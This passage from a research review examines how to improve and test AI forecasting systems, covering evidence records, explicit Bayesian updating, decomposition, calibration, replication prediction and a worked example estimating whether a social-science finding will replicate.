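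These rankings don't isolate the effect of any one part of the scaffolding. Developers who built the most elaborate systems may also have chosen better models or spent more on computing. To learn whether structured reasoning helps, researchers have to add it to a system while keeping everything else the same.

### Keeping a record of the evidence

Murphy ran such a comparison on the system described at the start, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). In BLF, the model keeps a running record of its probability, its level of confidence, the evidence, the open questions and the reason for each change in the probability. In the comparison version, the model had the same tools and access to everything it had found, but kept no record.

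Murphy tested three models on 400 questions and averaged five runs of each. The table shows the Brier Index, where higher is better, with 95% intervals for the overall change.

| Model | Without the record | Change, all questions | Change, market questions | Change, dataset questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.3) | +5.3 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) | +4.1 | −0.1 |
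| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The record helped both Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions, but did not help GPT-5.4. On market questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is equivalent to lowering the Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025.

Murphy doesn't know why the models differed. The record made repeated runs agree more closely for both Gemini models but not for GPT-5.4. However, averaging five runs had already removed most of the variation between them. If that variation was similar on every question, steadier forecasts can explain only about a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain on market questions. In that case, the record must also have improved the forecasts in another way, perhaps by leading to better searches or keeping important facts from getting lost in a long history. GPT-5.4 may already have kept track of the evidence in its own reasoning, though the experiment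 didn't test this.

A record can also help by making a model more likely to submit a forecast. In earlier tests, Kimi K2.5 submitted one on only 6% of market questions without the record, compared with 82% with it. Failed runs without the record counted as forecasts of 50%, while those with it kept the latest probability. Murphy left Kimi out of the comparison because its large gain came partly from avoiding these failures.

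Another experiment suggests that the record preserves most of what the model needs. On 100 new questions, Murphy compared the full system with a version that saw only its latest record and newest search result. On the 92 questions both versions completed, the version with less history scored 75.1 and the full system scored 72.7. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.4, so removing the earlier history may have helped and is unlikely to have done much harm.

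### Applying Bayes' rule explicitly

Despite its name, BLF doesn't calculate its probabilities with Bayes' rule. The model reads the new evidence and writes down a new number. Murphy also tested whether software could do better by applying the rule to the same evidence, in four steps:

1. The software starts from the market price, or from 50% if there isn't one.
2. A language model rates, from 0 to 10, how typical the new search results would be if the event were going to happen.
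3. In a separate call, it rates how typical they would be if the event were not going to happen.
4. The software turns the two ratings into a weight and adds it to the log odds.

The formulas are

weight = ln((rating if yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if no + 0.5))

final log odds = starting log odds + α × (sum of the weights).

The number α reduces every weight to allow for overlapping evidence. The table shows each version's Brier Index on 80 questions, using the value of α that worked best for that version.

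| Method | α | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate only | – | 63.1 |
| Ratings of the full search results | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| The same, with the query and BLF's record of earlier evidence | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Ratings of short summaries, with the query, the record and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| BLF's own updates | – | 70.4 |

The best explicit version improved the Brier score over the starting estimates by about 40% as much as BLF did. BLF still did better even though choosing α on the same 80 questions favored the explicit versions. However, the ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that Murphy used for most experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

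Double-counted evidence is another likely reason. Suppose a search finds five articles, and the model rates each one 8 if the event is going to happen and 4 if it isn't. Each has a weight of 0.64. If the articles are independent, it is correct to add all five weights, which raises a forecast from 50% to 96%. If all five repeat one press release, only one should count, and the forecast should be 65%. An α of 0.35 gives 75% in both cases, which is too low for the independent articles and too high for the copies. A model that reads the articles can notice that they share a source.

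Reducing every weight also weakens evidence that should settle the question. A single search can be rated at odds of at most 21 to 1, and an α of 0.35 reduces that to 2.9 to 1, so even an official announcement of the outcome could move a 50% forecast only to 74%.

The ratings may be poor substitutes for likelihoods. A routine news report looks typical whether or not the event will happen, even if one sentence in it is decisive. That may be why ratings of the full search results, which averaged about 7,600 characters, were almost useless, while ratings of summaries about a tenth as long did better. Asking the model directly for the ratio of the two likelihoods worked even worse, because the answers were often too large or pointed in the wrong direction.

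Adding weights also prevents the model from reconsidering what it already knows, because the explicit method changes its forecast only when a new search result arrives. It could not have made the correction in the run about WorldAtlas and the "Gulf of America", where the model lowered its forecast from 65% to 28% when submitting it, without a new search. The model had combined two things it already knew, that the page looked old and that the site's maps were fixed images. The other four runs missed this, and the average of all five was 57% for an event that didn't happen.

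### Sub-questions that guide a search

Some systems break a question into parts to decide what to look up. Cassi's system does this, but its high rank on ForecastBench doesn't show how much that step contributed. The model in BLF can similarly use its list of open questions to write the next search query, but Murphy could not test whether the list led to better searches.

Many sub-questions that don't fit into a calculation still help an assistant decide what to find out. To judge whether a published drug result will hold up in a larger trial, an assistant might ask how many patients the first trial had, whether the researchers chose the main outcome in advance, and how often similar results have held up. Only the last answer is a probability, and none of them is a step in a chain.

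Indirect evidence also suggests that information improves forecasts more than arithmetic does. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor helped only when it could search, and most of the gain in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* disappeared when the second model was not given the reasons behind the forecasts.

A direct test would compare three versions of one system, each using the same number of searches. The first would research only the original question. The second would research sub-questions, estimate their probabilities and have software calculate the answer from them. The third would receive the second's findings but forecast the original question directly. Comparing the first and third would measure the value of the information that sub-questions uncover, and comparing the second and third would measure the value of calculating the answer instead of forecasting it directly.

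## From tournament questions to the estimates a research assistant gives

A tournament question comes with a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer. People who ask an AI research assistant for an estimate often supply neither, and some of their questions, such as the one about the policing program, will never resolve.

### How research estimates differ

Long horizons make testing difficult even for questions that will eventually resolve. Testing a model's ten-year forecasts takes ten years because, as FutureSearch explains, a backtest can't cover them. The model would have to forecast from ten years ago for the outcome to be known today, and every current model learned about those years in training.

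Asking whether a finding will "hold up" doesn't specify a criterion, and the right answer can depend heavily on which one is used. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and judged the results by 13 criteria. The replication rate was 49.3% by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the original direction. Across all 13, it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, although some criteria suited only some of the papers.

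Users also decide what to ask about. Suppose half of all published findings replicate, but people mostly ask about findings they already doubt, and only a third of those replicate. An assistant calibrated across all findings could then be overconfident about the ones users ask about, unless its estimates account for the reasons for doubt.

### Conditional and causal questions, and AI progress

Many research questions are conditional, meaning they ask what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander asked staff at the Forecasting Research Institute whether AI systems' accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones. The institute had tested this about a year earlier and found that models then did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand them. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that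 AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They were working on a new benchmark.

This weakness would also affect decomposition, because both chains of events and weighted scenarios depend on conditional estimates.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the wrong answer to a causal question. In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues after it. A forecast conditional on a Democratic win would therefore give a higher probability of a bad economy, even if the win did no economic harm. The policing question has the same problem. A city may start a program because crime is unusually high, and unusually high crime often falls without a program.

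The institute's staff suggested that a model could approximate a causal forecast by making many conditional forecasts, each holding other relevant facts fixed. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but feasible for software. The result could still be wrong if the list omits something important, and Alexander knows of no study of how well the method works. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens over many replays.

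Forecasts of AI progress are a separate difficulty. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. Alexander's example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. One such miss is weak evidence, since about one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, though some experts don't think there is a problem.

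### What each method needs

The methods differ in whether a developer can use them without knowing any outcomes.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, or a record in the prompt | At least a hundred or so resolved questions like those to come |
| Training on outcomes | Usually thousands of resolved questions |
| Fitted corrections, and fitted weights for combining models | Often hundreds of resolved questions on similar topics |
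| Plain averaging | Several forecasts, preferably from different models |
| Consistency checks and projection | Related questions, answered separately |
| Decomposition | Parts that are easier to estimate than the whole |

Averaging, consistency checks and decomposition can therefore be used on the policing question as well as the one about the bill. Measuring how much they improve accuracy still requires known outcomes, so developers need resolved questions that resemble research questions. The results of new studies are a good source of these.

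### Predicting the results of studies

Early tests compared models with experts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed both groups pairs of abstracts, one real and one with its result altered. The models picked the real one 81.4% of the time and neuroscientists 63.4%. But choosing between two written results is much easier than predicting one from scratch.

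In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the 469 real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but were systematically too large. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) adds that simulated answers can look realistic even when the effects estimated from them are inaccurate. The errors varied substantially with the intervention, outcome and prompt.

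The most relevant test for a research assistant is a more recent paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). It gave models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect before the results could have entered their training data. The sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Without access to search, the models gave a best estimate and a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the result.

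On the 21 newest papers, GPT-6 Astra's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave an error of 0.035, and always predicting no effect gave 0.040. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges were close to calibrated, containing between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. The ranges from the oldest model, GPT-5.1, contained 65.3%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict.

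Nearly all of these studies were randomized trials, which can settle causal questions, so the results are some of the best evidence on how well models might answer a question like the one about policing. But Vivalt selected studies with detailed plans, and many questions came from the same paper, so the sample is less informative than 1,459 separate studies would be.

Repeated runs of one model added little here because their estimates had an average correlation of 97%. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra typically differed by about 0.01 standard deviations, so averaging them would probably reduce the model's squared error by less than 1%.

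Models have done much worse at judging their own reliability in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts were right about 20% of the time. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were and however predictable they rated the outcome, while the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. Vivalt's better result could be due to testing mostly newer models, studying a different field, or asking for ranges instead of ratings.

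A model can also rank hypotheses well but give poor probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell, and gave them up to 16 related experimental results. Claude Opus 5 rated a randomly chosen supported hypothesis above a randomly chosen unsupported one about 75% of the time. But neither its Brier score nor GPT-5.6 Sol's was significantly better than the score from always answering 50%.

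The models' probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the models leaned toward "no" rather than toward 50%. Correcting this takes an intercept that shifts the probabilities up, and extremizing could make it worse. The lean may be partly due to the test's design, because the researchers made exactly half of the hypotheses true. If most such hypotheses are false in practice, low probabilities would be reasonable. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

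Platt scaling came close to the calibration achieved by training a smaller model with a proper scoring rule, but only training improved the ranking of hypotheses. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Half of the hypotheses in each area were true, so the test doesn't show whether calibration would carry over to an area with a different base rate.

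### Predicting machine-learning experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that the general-purpose models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing when predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. Newer models do better on related tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of machine-learning experiments. The models' accuracy was halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the best that random variation in the results allows.

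*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested agents' forecasts for experiments they had designed. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed small experiments and gave the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from the other papers' experiments.

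The agents' own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions of the experiments, was less accurate by 0.006 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.021). Averaging forecasts from different models helped more. Six models forecasting the same experiments had an average score of about 0.193, while the mean of their forecasts scored 0.179. That gain is about three times what the AIA Forecaster got from averaging ten runs of one model, although the questions were different. The mean forecast only matched the best of the six models, but nobody could have been sure beforehand which model that would be.

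Four models stated probabilities that were too high for their own experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stated probabilities that were too low. The choice of threshold also affected whether an experiment passed. Four experiments based on one paper tested the same idea, and reviewers judged that all four results supported it. The three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth, with a threshold of 8 points, failed.

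*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that providing records of earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 within the same research setting. This could help more than switching to another model or increasing the reasoning effort. The records contained facts about the subject, not the model's past calibration, so they resemble the art history lecture in Stone and Opel's experiment more than a calibration curve.

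### Agents that write research reports

There is little evidence on how well calibrated complete research reports are, mainly because a long report on an open question has no reference answer to score it against. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026), which describes this problem, proposes an agent that estimates confidence in individual claims instead. Even if those estimates are calibrated, a report with 20 independent claims, each given 90% confidence, has only a 12% chance of being right about all of them.

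*DualStake* (2026) describes research agents as usually overconfident on questions that do have answers, unless their developers train them for calibration. Its method has the agent state its confidence after every search and after the final answer. In training, higher confidence increases both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The exact formula matters because, if the reward and penalty each equaled the stated confidence, an agent with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%, and the reward would not be proper.

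Recording an agent's confidence after each search could also reveal errors in how it updates. Igoe and colleagues showed models the experimental results one at a time and found that the models changed their probabilities by more than the evidence justified. The order of the results also affected the answers, and developers can check for this effect without knowing any outcomes.

### What stated confidence does to the user

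An assistant's stated confidence can change how confident its users are. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether this effect lasts after people stop using the AI. Three groups of novices practiced judging cell images with a classifier's predictions, and only the one that saw its cautious probabilities was better calibrated when judging alone afterward. Those probabilities were miscalibrated because they were much too cautious for a classifier that was right 94% of the time.

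At the start, almost half of the novices' judgments were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. That share fell below 40% in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the others. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no clear difference between them, so the group that saw the cautious probabilities seems to have learned mainly to give less extreme answers. That helps overconfident people but could harm those who are already too cautious, as the commercial course did for the intelligence analysts on one task.

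The paper concludes that the probability that best describes a model may not be the one that best teaches a person. The experiment measured what people did later without the AI, so it doesn't justify giving miscalibrated estimates to users who have a decision to make. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Li and coauthors, in which people's confidence in themselves moved toward the AI's average confidence. Most of them were overconfident at the start, and their calibration got worse.

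Access to a model can also improve people's forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that people who could question a chatbot based on GPT-4 predicted the results of a behavioral study more accurately.

### How well anyone can predict replications

Tyner and colleagues' replications were part of SCORE, a research program on the credibility of social science. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), human judgments collected in two different ways correctly predicted the outcomes of the program's replications 76% and 78% of the time. However, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that three automated systems could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not.

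The Center for Open Science then held a public competition for automated forecasts. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gives the results of the first round, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* give the others. The table uses each team's best submission, which slightly overstates how well the teams did.

| Round | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
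|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Before the second round, the teams received the outcomes of the first, which probably helped, although seven of the teams were new. The third round used claims from a different project, on health behavior, and calibration got worse. The center suspects that some teams anchored on the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. With only 41 claims, chance alone typically moves the replication rate by about 8 points. The center wants scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such forecasts.

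### A worked example

One claim in the competition was that people feel more pressed for time when they perceive more conflict between their goals. The original study had a p-value of 0.006. Suppose a user asks an AI research assistant how likely this finding is to replicate. The assistant's estimates below are invented, but the base rate is real.

| Step | Estimate | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
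| Define replication | – | Strong evidence that the definition changes the answer |
| Start from a base rate | 49% | Suggestive for people, weak for prompts to models |
| Average several runs | 58% | Yes, though gains from one model are small |
| Compare with a related estimate | 53% | Checks expose errors, but averaging the two may not improve the answer |
| Apply a correction | 53% | Only with outcomes from similar studies |
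| Word the answer | about 53% | Little direct evidence |

The assistant first defines success as a statistically significant effect in the same direction in a new study that uses the same method. It assumes the new study is large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. These conditions are close enough to those of Tyner and colleagues' replications for the assistant to use their success rate for papers, 49%. It does not adjust for discipline because the differences in rates between disciplines could easily be due to chance.

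It then researches the finding in five separate runs, which give 50%, 55%, 60%, 60% and 65%. The mean is 58%, and by the rule for averages, its expected Brier score is 0.0026 better than that of a run picked at random. Using several different models would probably help more.

For the related estimate, the assistant asks in new sessions whether the effect is real and how likely the new study is to detect it if so. The second answer should be well below 99%, because the effect may be smaller than the original study reported. In Tyner and colleagues' data, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study with a 99% chance of detecting the original effect has only about a 57% chance of detecting one half as large. Suppose the assistant gives an 80% chance that the effect is real and a 60% chance of detecting it. If there is no effect, the chance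 of a significant result in the right direction is 2.5%. The overall probability is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.485.

This estimate is almost 10 points below the direct one, so at least one is wrong. The assistant should reread the reasoning behind both before combining them. If it had assumed in several of the direct runs that the effect would be as large as in the original study, the lower estimate would deserve more weight. If neither looks more reliable, the assistant can use their average, 53%.

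Extremizing with the AIA Forecaster's multiplier would move the estimate only from 53% to 55%. An intercept could matter more, but a correction fitted to the competition's first two rounds might have made the third round's forecasts worse, because fewer of that round's claims replicated. If the assistant had answered 40% or 60% to each of the 262 claims in the first two rounds, the estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.31, too large to show whether its forecasts needed extremizing. SCORE's results are also public now, so newer models may have been trained on some of the outcomes. Without a better record, the assistant should leave the estimate at 53%.

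The answer could read: "A large new study using the same method has about a 53% chance of finding a statistically significant effect in the same direction. About half of social science papers pass this test. If the effect is real, it is probably smaller than the original study reported." The user can see from this wording which definition of replication the number refers to and how little the assistant's research moved its estimate from the base rate. The last sentence matters to anyone planning a new study, because a smaller effect takes more participants to detect.
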